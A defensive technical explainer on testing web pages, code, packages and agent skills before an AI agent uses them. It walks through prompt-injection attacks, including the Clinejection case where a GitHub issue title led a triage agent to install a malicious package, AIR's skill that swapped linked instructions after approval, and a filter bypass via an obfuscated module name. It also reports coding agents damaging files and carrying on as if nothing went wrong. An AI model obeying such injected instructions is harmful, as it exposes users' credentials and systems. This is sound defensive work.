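None of the 80 attempts succeeded, but that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.5%. The agent completed 56 of 80 tasks when attacked through descriptions and 61 of 80 with no attack, a difference small enough to be chance.

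Both attacks that still succeeded did so because the main agent called a malicious tool based on its name, before the quarantine agent could intercept the text meant to trigger the call. An attacker who knew the quarantine agent's prompt and received feedback used the same weakness to get 15 of 16 attacks through, typically after one rewrite. Lee and colleagues suggest holding back all tool calls until the system has checked everything the agent can see, including names.

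They also found that text from a page can still affect the agent after it moves to another page. When they removed a malicious tool as the agent left the page, the attack success rate fell only from 80% to 70%, because the tool's earlier output was still in the conversation. When they also marked that output as invalid, the rate fell to zero. A defender who discovers an injection late therefore has to close the page and remove the injected text from the agent's history.

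The quarantine agent judges content instead of attempting the user's task with imitation tools. The two BrowseSafe studies and WebMCP-Phalanx each measure only parts of the procedure in the printer example, in which a system runs each page's scripts, compares its displayed and extracted text, and runs a trial agent before letting the page through. Their detection rates can't simply be combined.

### Pages that vary by visitor

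A web server creates a response for each request, so the test browser and the agent may receive different pages from the same address. Researchers call this cloaking when a site does it to hide its true content. *Cloaker Catcher* (2017) lists clues a server can use to choose which page to send, including the browser's identification, the visitor's network address and the page the visitor came from. A scam site may send a harmless page to security companies' network addresses and the real page to customers.

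*A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a site that recognises an AI agent can send it a poisoned page that human visitors never see, so a person who checks the address would find nothing wrong. Site owners may also have legitimate reasons to show agents different content, such as keeping their articles from automated collection. Khodayari and colleagues describe such defences as recent and not yet widely adopted.

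Servers can also change a page over time without identifying the visitor. The printer page could be harmless during the test and contain the white sentence a minute later.

A defender can request the page under several identities and compare the responses. *The Chameleon Attack* (2020) describes earlier detectors of this kind, including one that learned to recognise suspicious differences between the pages that different browser profiles received. But legitimate pages differ too, because they show new advertisements, local prices or the latest news. The comparison also can't reveal a version that the server sends only to the real agent.

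### Using the same copy for the test and the task

A simpler solution is to request the page once, test it and give the agent that same copy. It then doesn't matter what the server would send to anyone else. The request should come from the agent's usual network address with its usual browser identification, so that the agent gets a useful page.

The copy has to include everything the agent will read. In the printer example, the defender saves the text and images after the scripts have run, then prevents the saved page from running scripts or contacting the server. Otherwise, a script could add the white sentence after the test. If the agent follows a link, the new page needs its own test.

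This works well for articles, manuals and most product descriptions, but less well for three kinds of page:

- **Pages behind a login.** A disposable browser without the user's login gets only the login page. If the defender supplies the login, an untested page may be able to act on the user's account during the test.
- **Live data.** A saved price or seat reservation page may be out of date by the time the agent uses it. Fetching it again produces a new, untested copy.
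- **Multi-step forms.** Each answer determines the next page, and the server keeps track of progress. Testing the final step could place an order, and repeating it for the real agent could place another.

For these pages, the defender can keep one isolated browser for the whole session and check each response before the agent reads it. The browser must then hold the user's login and perform real actions, so a malicious page can do harm even though the browser is isolated. The defender can still pause before a purchase or message and ask the user to confirm the details.

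### The delay on a task of 30 pages

Suppose the printer comparison requires 30 pages. Let c be the time to classify a page, w the extra time to let its scripts finish, and r the time for a trial response. If a share p of the pages gets the full test, the total delay for n pages, tested one after another, is:

T = n(c + p(w + r))

BrowseSafe-Guard needs about 0.08 seconds for a Markdown page. The table assumes that the trial response takes 5 seconds and that the scripts need either 5 seconds or the 30 seconds that Khodayari and colleagues allowed.

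| Check | Delay for 30 pages |
|---|---|
| Classifier only | about 2 seconds |
| Full test of the 7% of pages that the classifier flags | about 23 seconds |
| Full test of every page, with a 5-second wait | about 5 minutes |
| Full test of every page, with a 30-second wait | about 18 minutes |

The estimates exclude the time to start each browser and any repeated trials. Running three trial responses per page in sequence would increase the 5-minute delay to about 10 minutes.

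Testing only flagged pages is much faster, but it misses every injection that the classifier misses. Testing every page is more practical when the agent can open several at once, such as ten search results, because the system can test them together. Testing 30 pages in three batches would take about 30 seconds instead of 5 minutes. This doesn't help when the agent has to read one page to find the next. A service with many users could also reuse tested copies of public pages, as long as it replaces them before prices and other details go out of date.

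## Rehearsing generated code, packages and data files

A coding agent often runs untested code that it has just written. The defender can rehearse this code by running it on a copy of the agent's files and applying the changes to the originals only if they fit the task. The same method works for packages the agent installs and for data files that can contain code.

### Why a filter on the code isn't enough

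NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes an attack on PandasAI, a library that uses a model to turn questions about data into Python code and then runs it. PandasAI filtered out dangerous operations before running the code, but NVIDIA's security team got past the filter by reaching a forbidden module through a library that the filter allowed. Their demonstration code stored the module's name, "os", as "nr" and moved each letter forward one place in the alphabet as it ran, much as the script in the earlier example restores TEST from UFTU. The code then opened the computer's calculator.

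A rehearsal would have recorded a calculator starting in response to a question about sales figures, however the code hid the name.

Asking the user to approve each command has a similar weakness. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They point out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Agents also often failed to notice the damage, and in 68% of the reports that describe their reaction, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

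### A rehearsal, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test in a program that converts dates. The agent writes code that corrects the file dates.py, runs a set-up script that came with the project, and then runs the test. The set-up script also edits .bashrc, the start-up file for command-line sessions.

1. The defender copies the project and the user's settings into a sandbox, with fake passwords and keys in place of the real ones.
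2. The agent's code runs there while a monitor records the files it changes, the processes it starts and the addresses it contacts.
3. The defender compares this record with the task.
4. The defender applies the changes that fit the task and discards the rest.

In this case, the comparison might look like this.

| Recorded effect | Does it fit the task? |
|---|---|
| Two lines changed in dates.py | Yes |
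| Python and the test program started | Yes |
| Temporary files created by the test program | Yes, as a by-product |
| One line added to .bashrc that downloads and runs a program | No |

The record contains no network connection because the new line runs only when someone opens a new command-line session. The defender can open a new session in the sandbox to see what the line downloads.

An edit to .bashrc can be legitimate, but converting dates doesn't require a download every time a shell starts, so the defender should discard this edit. The defender then has to rerun the test with only the change to dates.py, in case it passed because of something else the script did.

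As with a tested web page, the defender should pass along the tested copy of dates.py rather than run the agent's code again in the real project.

### Which effects can be undone

Discarding the sandbox removes every change to local files, but it has no effect on anything that has already left the machine.

| Effect | Can the defender undo it? |
|---|---|
| Edited, deleted or new local file | Yes, from the original copy |
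| Package installed in the sandbox | Yes, by discarding the sandbox |
| Server rented from a cloud company | Partly, by shutting it down, though the user pays for the time it ran |
| Payment | Only if the recipient or the bank returns the money |
| Sent email | No, although the user can send a correction |
| Password or key sent to a stranger | No, but the user can replace it |

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) suggests pairing remote actions with compensating ones, such as shutting down a server that the agent has just started. The defender must know in advance how to reverse each action, and some actions cannot be reversed.

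The rehearsal has to hold back messages, payments and changes to remote systems. A monitor can record each request and return a fake reply, but the code's later steps then depend on that reply. If the code books a flight and uses the booking number to reserve a seat, the rehearsal can show that it tries to do both, but not whether the airline would accept either request. The user can check the held requests before the agent sends them.

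### Systems that stage an agent's changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, without first copying the whole disk. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and updates a map so that the file's name points there. Deleting or renaming a file changes only the map. The agent sees the updated files, while the originals stay the same. At the end of the session, the user reviews the differences and commits or discards them, and the agent can't commit its own changes.

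YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back and try something else. In the date example, the agent would see the edit to .bashrc as soon as the set-up script finished.

A program can also do harm by reading a file, so YoloFS pauses any program that tries to open a sensitive file outside the project and asks the user for permission. Files inside the project need no permission by default, so a script could still read a password stored there and send it away. A rehearsal therefore also needs fake credentials and a network monitor.

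The team tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in one task, where it inspected the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. With only 11 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with YoloFS is about 39% to 94%. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot.

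In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to be part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal. YoloFS still held the deletion for the user to review, but the study used an automated driver instead of real users, so it doesn't show how often people would notice.

On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of questions to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. In a test that involved building the Linux kernel, YoloFS ran about as fast as an ordinary file system, but committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

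Yan's simpler prototype copies the project folder before any command that might change it and restores the copy if the command fails. It restored the folder after all 20 induced failures. Copying a 250 MB project raised the time for one package installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of 39% (the paper gives 14.5%, which doesn't match these times). However, the prototype keeps the changes whenever a command reports success. It would keep the edit to .bashrc because the set-up script finished normally.

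Some agents try many solutions and return to an earlier state after each failure, so they need faster resets. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that saves and restores files and running programs within milliseconds by copying only what has changed since the last save. Starting a new container or restoring a small virtual machine takes hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds.

### Packages that run code during installation

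Fixing the date program might also require a package from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Installing an npm package can run scripts with the user's full privileges before the agent uses the package. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,420 malicious package versions and found that 72% abused these scripts. In 21%, the install script was the only malicious part. The paper cites earlier research in which only 2.2% of npm packages declared install scripts, so an agent can often switch the scripts off without losing anything. Malicious code elsewhere in the package would still run when the agent used the package.

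Registries can also test packages on behalf of all their users. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Package Analysis* project monitors registries for new packages, runs each one in a sandbox, and stores its system calls and network traffic to identify which files it accesses, which addresses it connects to and which commands it runs. The project also looks for changes between versions. *Introducing Package Analysis* (Brown and Wheeler, 2022) reports that the project found more than 200 malicious packages in its first month, but doesn't give a detection or false-positive rate.

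*DySec* (2025) describes a package, phpass, that evaded detection by decoding its harmful code only during installation. It then sent the user's cloud keys to an attacker.

### Detection and false alarms for packages

Guo and colleagues tested package detectors on their collection of malicious packages and on 7,288 popular harmless ones. The table shows five of the detectors, with false-positive rates calculated from the published results.

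| Detector | Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj (trace) | Runs the package | 95.5% | 63.9% |
| Packj (static) | Looks for sensitive functions in the code | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| ProfMal | Analyses the code and runs parts of it | 77.5% | 1.7% |
| GuardDog | Rules and taint tracking in the code | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with reports of known attacks | 93.8% | 1.5% |

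Packj's dynamic version produced fewer false alarms than its static one but still flagged almost two-thirds of the harmless packages. Like SkillDetonate without taint tracking, it reports sensitive actions without showing whether the package needs them for its purpose.

Adding a dynamic test to a good static one brought little benefit in an experiment by Guo and colleagues. When they required both IntelGuard and the dynamic version of Packj to flag a package, the share of correct alarms rose from 98.2% to 98.7%, but the detection rate fell to 90.2%.

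The collection gives static tools an advantage because 80% of the malicious packages used no evasion techniques, which the researchers attribute to npm not scanning packages before publication. They also used GuardDog to find the suspicious code that their experts then judged, which may have favoured GuardDog. However, popular packages tend to cause more false alarms than ordinary ones, so all the false-positive rates may be lower on a typical sample.

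PyPI results are similarly mixed. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites an accuracy of 96% for DySec, which watches packages as they run, but false-positive rates of 15% to 30% for current PyPI detectors. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports much better results from a detector tuned to flag only about 0.1% of harmless packages. Over 37 days, the detector checked 91,949 PyPI packages and raised about 2.5 correct alarms and two false ones a day. At Packj's false-positive rate, the same packages would have triggered nearly 1,600 false alarms a day. The study can't show how many malicious packages the stricter setting missed.

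### Package names that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can collect these names, register packages under them and wait for an agent or developer to install one, a tactic researchers call slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and checked every package name in the 199,840 answers. Invented names made up between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions, depending on the model. A study of models from 2024 had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. All five newer models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered just one of them as a package could catch users of several companies' models.

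Attackers have registered few of these names so far. About 1% of the invented names had an owner six months later, and names from a list that Churilov accidentally made public were no more likely to have an owner. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malware that the registries removed.

If nobody has registered an invented package name, the installation fails and the agent has to find another package. The name becomes dangerous only once someone registers it, so checking that it exists doesn't protect the user. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the invented names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A simple lookup would have accepted all of these. Their detector also uses a classifier trained on features of the name and the package's registry entry.

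A rehearsal would run an unfamiliar package's install script with fake credentials. The defender also has to check that the package is the one the agent needed, because a lookalike could install without doing anything suspicious.

### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its maintainers added a second agent, based on Claude, to sort the problem reports, or issues, that people post on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the sorting agent could run commands. Khan, in *Clinejection*, the account by the researcher who found the weakness, explains how the title of one issue could lead to the theft of Cline's publishing keys:

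1. The title claims that a tool has failed and asks the agent to install a helper package. The package appears to come from Cline's own repository but actually comes from an attacker's copy.
2. The package's install script runs before the agent can inspect it.
3. The script fills the storage that Cline's automated jobs share with more than 10 GB of junk, so GitHub deletes the older contents. It then puts altered packages in their place.
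4. The job that publishes Cline's nightly version loads these packages, and the attacker's code copies the publishing keys.

Khan tried the first two steps on a copy of the repository, and the agent installed the package every time. He reported the problem on 1 January 2026 but got no answer from Cline until he published his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the sorting agent and replaced its keys, but deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active.

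On 17 February, somebody used that key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was unchanged, but a new install script added OpenClaw, the agent behind the ClawHub marketplace, to the user's machine. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the release was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script didn't start its background service.

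It isn't certain that the attacker got the key through the sorting agent. Khan calls this the most obvious route and found signs of tampering with the shared storage around the start of February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before Khan's article came out, then used the same injection. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method.

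If the attack did follow Khan's route, a defender could have tested for it at four points.

| Point in the attack | Test | What it would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the title | Replay the step with and without the title | The agent proposes an installation only because of the title |
| The agent installs the helper | Run the installation without real keys or shared storage | The install script contacts an unknown server |
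| The nightly job loads its packages | Compare them with fresh downloads | The packages have changed |
| A user installs version 2.3.0 | Compare the installation with the previous version's | A new script installs a second agent |

The first test would probably have been the most useful. Sorting issues shouldn't require installing anything, and the agent obeyed the title so consistently that a trial agent would probably have obeyed it too.

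The second test needs better isolation than the sorting agent had. GitHub normally runs each such job on a fresh virtual machine, but this didn't protect Cline because the job could write to storage that the publishing job later relied on. A rehearsal that shared this storage could itself have carried out the attack.

A test that checked only for stolen data or known malware would probably have passed version 2.3.0. Comparing it with the previous version would have revealed the new install script, which was the only difference. GitHub Next uses the release as an example of why package checks should treat a new install script as a warning sign.

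None of these tests could have stopped someone from using the stolen key on 17 February. By then, Cline's only protection was to cancel the key, which it believed it had already done.

### Data files that can run code

Some files that look like data contain instructions for a computer. Python's pickle format, which many developers have used to share trained models, stores a list of steps for rebuilding an object. A step can call any available Python function, so loading a malicious model file can run a command even if the agent never uses the model.

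Loading a model file is easy to rehearse because the program should normally just read the file and fill some memory. If it starts a command line or contacts a server, the file is almost certainly malicious or broken. After a clean run, the defender can save the model's weights in a format such as safetensors, which cannot store function calls, and give the agent only that copy.

Notebooks, which data scientists use to combine text, code and results, are less predictable. Opening one normally displays the code without running it, but an agent that has to reproduce the results will run it. The code may legitimately download data or install packages, so the defender has to compare what the code does with the task, as in the date example.

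Office documents can contain macros, small programs that may run when someone opens the file. An agent that extracts the text doesn't run them, but an agent that opens a spreadsheet in an office program to recalculate it might. The defender can first open the document in a disposable virtual machine with macros enabled and watch what they do. Filling in cells is probably part of a macro's legitimate function, but downloading a program probably isn't. If the agent needs only the text or the numbers, the defender can extract those and discard the macros without judging whether they are safe.

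### Data that is only false

Suppose the spreadsheet has no macros, but somebody has changed the price of a part from €48 to €4.80. A user asks an agent to calculate the cost of 1,000 of them. The agent reads the file and writes €4,800 in the budget instead of €48,000. It opens the same files and makes the same system calls as it would with the correct price.

A replay doesn't help either, because the agent is supposed to use the price whether or not it is correct. AgentSentry missed the poisoned contact list for the same reason. Converting a model file to safetensors has a similar limit, because it removes any hidden commands but keeps numbers that an attacker has altered to make the model give wrong answers.

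To find the false price, the defender needs information from outside the file, such as the supplier's website or last year's invoice. Even a rough rule would help, such as requiring the user to confirm any price that has fallen by more than half since the last order. But this rule would miss a change from €48 to €44, which would still make the budget €4,000 too low.

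## Why a clean test run does not prove content safe

A clean run shows that content did no visible harm in one environment, on one task, for a few minutes. The user wants to know whether it will ever do harm, and Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no test can determine this correctly for every program.

### A program that does the opposite

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen describes a program that runs a virus detector on itself and infects another program only if the detector classifies it as "not a virus". Either verdict is wrong, so no detector can classify every program correctly.

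Running the program instead of reading it doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a sandbox runs each program for five minutes and passes it if nothing bad happens. Cohen's program starts its own copy of the sandbox, which needs five minutes to return a result. The outer sandbox reaches its time limit first, detects no harm, and passes the program. On a user's computer, the program waits for its copy to return the same result and then infects a file. The defender could reject every program still running after five minutes, but Cohen's program would then do nothing, so the sandbox would have rejected a harmless program.

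Evans argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that no virus detector can be perfect, because a perfect one would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that. To connect the two problems, Evans redirects a program's file changes to a temporary copy, so that it can't infect anything, and adds a step that infects a file once the program has finished. The combined program is a virus only if the original one finishes. A longer test run doesn't solve the problem, because for any number of steps a tester allows, there is a program that finishes one step later. Evans adds that similar arguments apply to almost any interesting behaviour, which would include stealing a password.

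### What the proof leaves possible

The proof rules out a detector that always gives an answer and is always right. A detector can still be right nearly all the time. It can also avoid one kind of error completely, since flagging every program misses no viruses and flagging none causes no false alarms. The proof doesn't establish how many mistakes a detector must make, or whether they would involve programs that anyone is likely to write. Cohen points out that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, and that for any particular detector there is a virus that can evade it.

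Real computers have limited memory, so in theory a tester could run a program until it finished or returned to an earlier state, which would mean it loops forever. But even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2¹³¹⁰⁷² different states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (Evans gives 81 digits), so the test could take longer than anyone could wait.

Running a program in a sandbox can settle a narrow question, such as whether it contacts an unapproved address within five minutes on a particular machine with particular inputs. The program may still behave differently with other inputs, on other machines or at a later time. For text, the result also depends on which model reads it.

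### Code that doesn't run during the test

Programs check conditions, such as the date or a server's reply, to decide what to do next. A test run follows only the branches whose conditions hold at the time. In *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues ran 100,000 Windows programs, 86,000 of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. On average, the malicious programs executed only about 22% of their own code and the harmless ones about 24%, so a large amount of unused code isn't a sign of malice.

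Forced execution makes a program follow branches that it would otherwise skip. *X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a program that redirects visitors from one website to another address, but only after receiving a particular input. The paper's tool first runs the program normally with random inputs. It then reruns the program and overrides the result of one or two checks, so the redirection happens without that input.

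A forced branch often needs data that the program would normally have prepared before reaching it. Without that data, the program may use an invalid memory address and crash. X-Force detects the invalid address, allocates some memory and corrects every related address so that the program can continue. In the example, the website's name may be random, but the analyst can still see the redirection.

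Trying every combination of branches quickly becomes impractical. A program with 20 independent yes-or-no checks has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible paths. Overriding only one or two checks at a time takes 20 + 190 = 210 runs, but misses any harm that depends on three unusual conditions at once.

X-Force is also slow. *PMP*, by You, Zhang and colleagues, cites an earlier measurement that X-Force made programs run 473 times slower, so one second of normal execution would take almost eight minutes. Their tool fills a block of memory before the run with values that point back into the same block if the program uses them as addresses. Most invalid addresses then cause no crash, and the tool doesn't have to follow every memory operation. The team reports that it was 84 times faster than X-Force and exposed 98% more malicious behaviours in 400 recent malware samples.

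Forced execution can also show behaviour that could never occur in normal use. For example, a clean-up tool might delete a folder only after the user confirms. If the defender forces the program past that check, the record shows a deletion without consent. A harmful action in a forced run is therefore a reason to investigate what would normally trigger it, but not enough reason to reject the program.

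The method works on machine code, where each check is an instruction that a tool can override. An agent skill can state a condition in ordinary language, such as "when the user asks about salaries", which leaves no machine instruction to override. The defender has to create a task that meets the condition, as *Runtime Skill Audit* does. Ji and colleagues pass new instructions on to the agent during a run, but even these appear only if the test task leads the skill to that point.

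### Programs that behave differently under test

A program may do nothing in a sandbox because it has detected the sandbox, or just because the sandbox lacks something the program needs. Blackmoon, a malware family in the study by Küchler and colleagues, tries to insert code into certain other programs and stops if none of them is running. None was running in the sandbox, so the malware ended.

The team excluded about one in ten malicious programs, and about the same share of harmless ones, from its main analysis because they did too little. Some were missing files or needed settings that the sandbox didn't provide. Inactivity is therefore weak evidence of whether a program is malicious, and a defender should record such a test as inconclusive, not as a pass. The paper cites an older estimate by the security company Symantec that 18% of malware samples would not run in a virtual machine in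 2014.

A more realistic sandbox helps, but close monitoring makes the sandbox easier to detect, partly because monitoring slows programs down. Severi (2018) describes this as a choice between deep analysis and transparency, where transparency means that the program can't detect the monitoring.

Recording a run and analysing it afterwards reduces this conflict. Küchler and colleagues recorded enough information to reproduce a run exactly, then did the slow analysis on the reproduction. The malware's original run had already finished, so the analysis couldn't affect it. Recording still made test programs run 1.4 to 3.7 times slower than in an ordinary sandbox.

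Another remedy is to run the same program in several environments and compare the results, as Lindorfer and others did in 2011 and the BareCloud project did in 2014. If a program steals files on a physical computer but exits immediately in a virtual machine, the theft is enough to reject it, and a test in the virtual machine alone would have missed it. A difference without any harmful action is weaker evidence, since harmless programs such as the Roblox launcher can also behave differently in different sandboxes. Comparison fails if none of the test environments meets the condition that triggers the harm. For example, a program that attacks only one company's computers could behave identically in every sandbox outside that company.

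### Harm that comes after the test

Küchler and colleagues measured how long sandboxes watch a program by writing a harmless one that contacted their server every ten seconds. They submitted it to VirusTotal and several online sandboxes, and within a month 32 sandboxes had run it. Twenty-three ran it once, for between 30 seconds and four minutes. Four shortened the program's waiting periods to observe more of its activity in two or three minutes. The other five ran it several times over the month, for two or three minutes each time.

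These short tests can capture most of the code that a program runs in a longer test. In the team's 15-minute runs, 98% of the code that ran had done so within the first two minutes. Programs often kept making system calls after that, but mostly by repeating the same code. Even for malware that was still active after 15 minutes, over 90% of the code it used had run in the first minute. The first two minutes also gave a classifier the most useful information.

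The 98% doesn't include code that would have run an hour or a month later, or the roughly 78% of an average malicious program's code that never ran. Code that has already run can also do new damage when it runs again, for instance by contacting a different server. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Rossow and others that ran malware for up to an hour. The first five minutes revealed 95% of the network protocols it used but only 23.6% of the addresses it contacted. Malware therefore has to run in a sandbox for longer to identify an attacker's servers than to recognise the type of activity.

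Some malware waits long enough that a test run can end before it does anything harmful. In the 2021 study, 3.1% of the malicious programs paused for more than three minutes in total, and 2.3% for more than ten. The researchers ended each pause immediately and moved the sandbox's clock forward by the same amount. Most of the 32 sandboxes didn't shorten pauses, and the researchers estimate that such sandboxes miss 2% to 3% of the samples they test.

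Skipping pauses doesn't help if the program is waiting for an event, such as the new command-line session in the .bashrc example. The defender has to trigger that event. If the program is waiting for a command from its owner, the defender may be unable to produce the right one. Repeating the test on later days can catch some of these cases, but users who installed the program in the meantime have already run it.

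### Why the same text can pass one run and fail the next

If the test agent ignores a malicious instruction, as happened in most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills, a different model might still follow it. The same model might also follow it on another attempt, because its output is usually partly random.

If harm appears with probability p in each independent run, the chance that n runs all miss it is:

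(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.3, this is 17% after five runs and 3% after ten. Rarer harm takes many more runs to find.

| Chance of harm in each run | All 5 runs miss it | All 10 runs miss it | Runs needed to reduce the chance of a miss to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 13 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 90 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 459 |

Rare harm still matters when many people use a skill. If a skill does harm in 1% of runs and 10,000 users each run it once, about 100 of them will be affected, yet the skill would pass a ten-run test 90% of the time. After ten clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that the harm rate is below about 26%.

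The formula assumes that the runs are independent. This fails when the runs share something that prevents the harm. Suppose an attack always works on three out of ten models and never on the other seven, so p is 0.3 for a model chosen at random. If the defender picks one model at random and runs it ten times, the chance of missing the attack is 70% instead of 3%, because every run on a resistant model will be clean. To get down to 3%, the defender would have to choose a model at random for each run.

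An average success rate doesn't show how often each skill succeeds. For example, the 28.7% success rate that Jia and colleagues measured with GPT-5.4 could mean that each skill succeeds in about three runs out of ten, or that about three in ten skills succeed every time and the rest never do. Repeated runs on the same model would help a lot in the first case and not at all in the second.

If every run takes place on the same day, on the same machine and with the same user request, none can reveal harm that needs a different date, file or task. If the operator has set the model to always choose the most likely word, the runs may be almost identical. Dividing ten runs among several models, tasks and environments is therefore better than repeating one test ten times. The models tested should include the one the real agent uses, and the defender should test again when the provider replaces it.

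More test runs also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each run independently has a 2% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one in ten runs is about 18%. In practice the increase may be smaller, because many false alarms have a fixed cause, such as a legitimate address missing from the approved list, and would appear in every run.

### The skill that AIR placed in marketplaces

Even a perfect test applies only to the content the defender tested. In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed how a skill's effect can change after approval even when the skill itself stays the same.

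AIR's skill offered to design a landing page, the first page visitors to a website see, after a short interview about the user's brand. According to Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, the skill named a real Google design tool, Stitch, and told the agent to read its documentation and install anything missing without bothering the user. Honest developers give similar instructions for new software, but this documentation link led to a website that AIR controlled, with an address that resembled the product's name.

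Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that every skill scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked a fake skill safe. The skill contained no malicious code. AIR promoted it with an Instagram advertisement and, after the scans, changed the content the skill linked to. The new content was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

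AIR, which sells security products, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* repeats the number, but Sequoia has invested in AIR, so this isn't independent confirmation. The weakness doesn't depend on the exact number. Hoppe examined the skill's file and review history on GitHub and found the file still available in September.

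Running the skill before AIR changed the page would probably not have revealed theft, because the later instructions didn't exist yet. A strict sandbox might still have flagged the skill if the agent installed software from an address not on its approved list, but it would also have flagged many legitimate skills that install their own tools. The definition of skill malware used by Ji and colleagues covers only harm that comes entirely from the skill's own contents, so it seems to exclude cases like this one.

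Many other skills depend on outside pages. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that take instructions from unverified outside sources. Even if most of their developers are honest, users are at risk if someone else gains control of a page. According to Sequoia Capital, AIR found 925 live skills that relied on dead links, registered the abandoned addresses, and could then control what about 134,000 agents received. These figures also come from AIR's own research.

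### Keeping the tested version

A content hash can ensure that the agent runs the version that passed the test. The marketplace records a hash of each approved file, and the agent's software refuses any file that doesn't match. This would have stopped the attackers on skills.sh from changing skills after installation. It wouldn't have stopped AIR's skill, because the file still matched its hash after the page it linked to had changed.

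The marketplace could also record a hash of every linked page. The agent would then reject a page if even one word had changed, which works well for a finished manual but badly for documentation that is updated every week. Some pages contain a date or an advertisement that changes on every visit, so the marketplace would need to hash only the text that the agent reads.

Blocking remote instructions is more reliable. The developer has to include all the instructions in the skill, and the agent doesn't take further instructions from outside pages. The simplest way for the defender to enforce this is to prevent the skill from opening outside pages at all. But this would break many of the 17,800 add-ons until their developers added the missing text, and some skills need current information from the web to work.

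A rule that lets the agent read outside pages but not follow their instructions is harder to enforce. In a replay, the agent would propose installing the software because of the page, but the skill had told it to use that page to install the software. The defender would face the same problem as when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email, and would need to know who controls the page.

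A list of approved addresses can supply part of that information. It could have included Google's real site and left out AIR's imitation. But it would not have protected the skills with dead links if their addresses were legitimate when approved, because those addresses later changed owners. The marketplace would also have to check periodically that each address still belongs to the same organisation.

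Repeated testing requires the fewest changes from developers, but it leaves users exposed to harmful changes made between tests. If the marketplace tests every 24 hours and a page changes at a random time, the next test begins an average of 12 hours later. That test may also miss the harm, either for any of the reasons above or because the server sends the tester a different page than it sends users.

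These measures work best together. A marketplace can require developers to include their instructions, test the complete package and use hashes to make sure it stays unchanged. If a skill needs a live page, the marketplace can check the page's hash every hour and rerun the full test only when the text changes. The agent should keep using the last tested copy until the new one passes. This guarantees that the agent reads the text the defender tested, but not that the text is true or that every model will respond to it the same way.

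## Costs, and how screening compares with limiting what an agent can do

Screening helps only if the defender recognises bad content. Restricting what the agent can do limits the harm even when the defender misses bad content, but it also prevents the agent from completing some of its tasks.

### Taking tools away before the agent reads

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent has the user's account number and a tool for opening web pages. The email contains an instruction to open an attacker's web address with the account number added at the end. If the agent follows the instruction, the number appears in the attacker's server log.

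Dongol (2026) proves in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that an injection reveals nothing the planned task wouldn't have revealed anyway if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, software outside the model has permanently removed every tool the injection could use. The proof covers any wording of the injection, but assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the attacker can't learn anything from the timing of messages.

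The summary doesn't need the web tool, so the user loses nothing. But if the user also wants the agent to answer the email, the agent has to send a message after reading untrusted text, which the restriction prevents. Software that blocked every action would also meet Dongol's definition of security, so a defender has to count completed tasks as well as leaks.

The agent could instead ask the user to approve each message. Dongol shows that the user has to approve the exact text. If the approval only unlocks the email tool for one message, an injection can make the agent email private data before it sends the approved reply. People also stop reading such requests. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company then added a sandbox that lets the agent read files and edit those in the project, but blocks network access by default. This reduced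 prompts by 84%.

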